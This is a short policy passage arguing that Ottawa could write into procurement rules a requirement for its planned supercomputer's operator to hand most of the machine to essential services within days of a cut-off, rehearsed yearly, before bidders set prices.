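Ottawa may not need a separate site, because its planned supercomputer would be about this size. The government could require the operator to hand over most of the machine to essential services within days of a cut-off, and to rehearse the handover every year. Researchers would lose time on the machine during an emergency, and the rehearsals would cost some money. The requirement would be cheap if Ottawa put it in the rules before bidders set their prices. If it waited until the operator had designed the machine for research and promised the time to universities,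 it would have to buy that time back.
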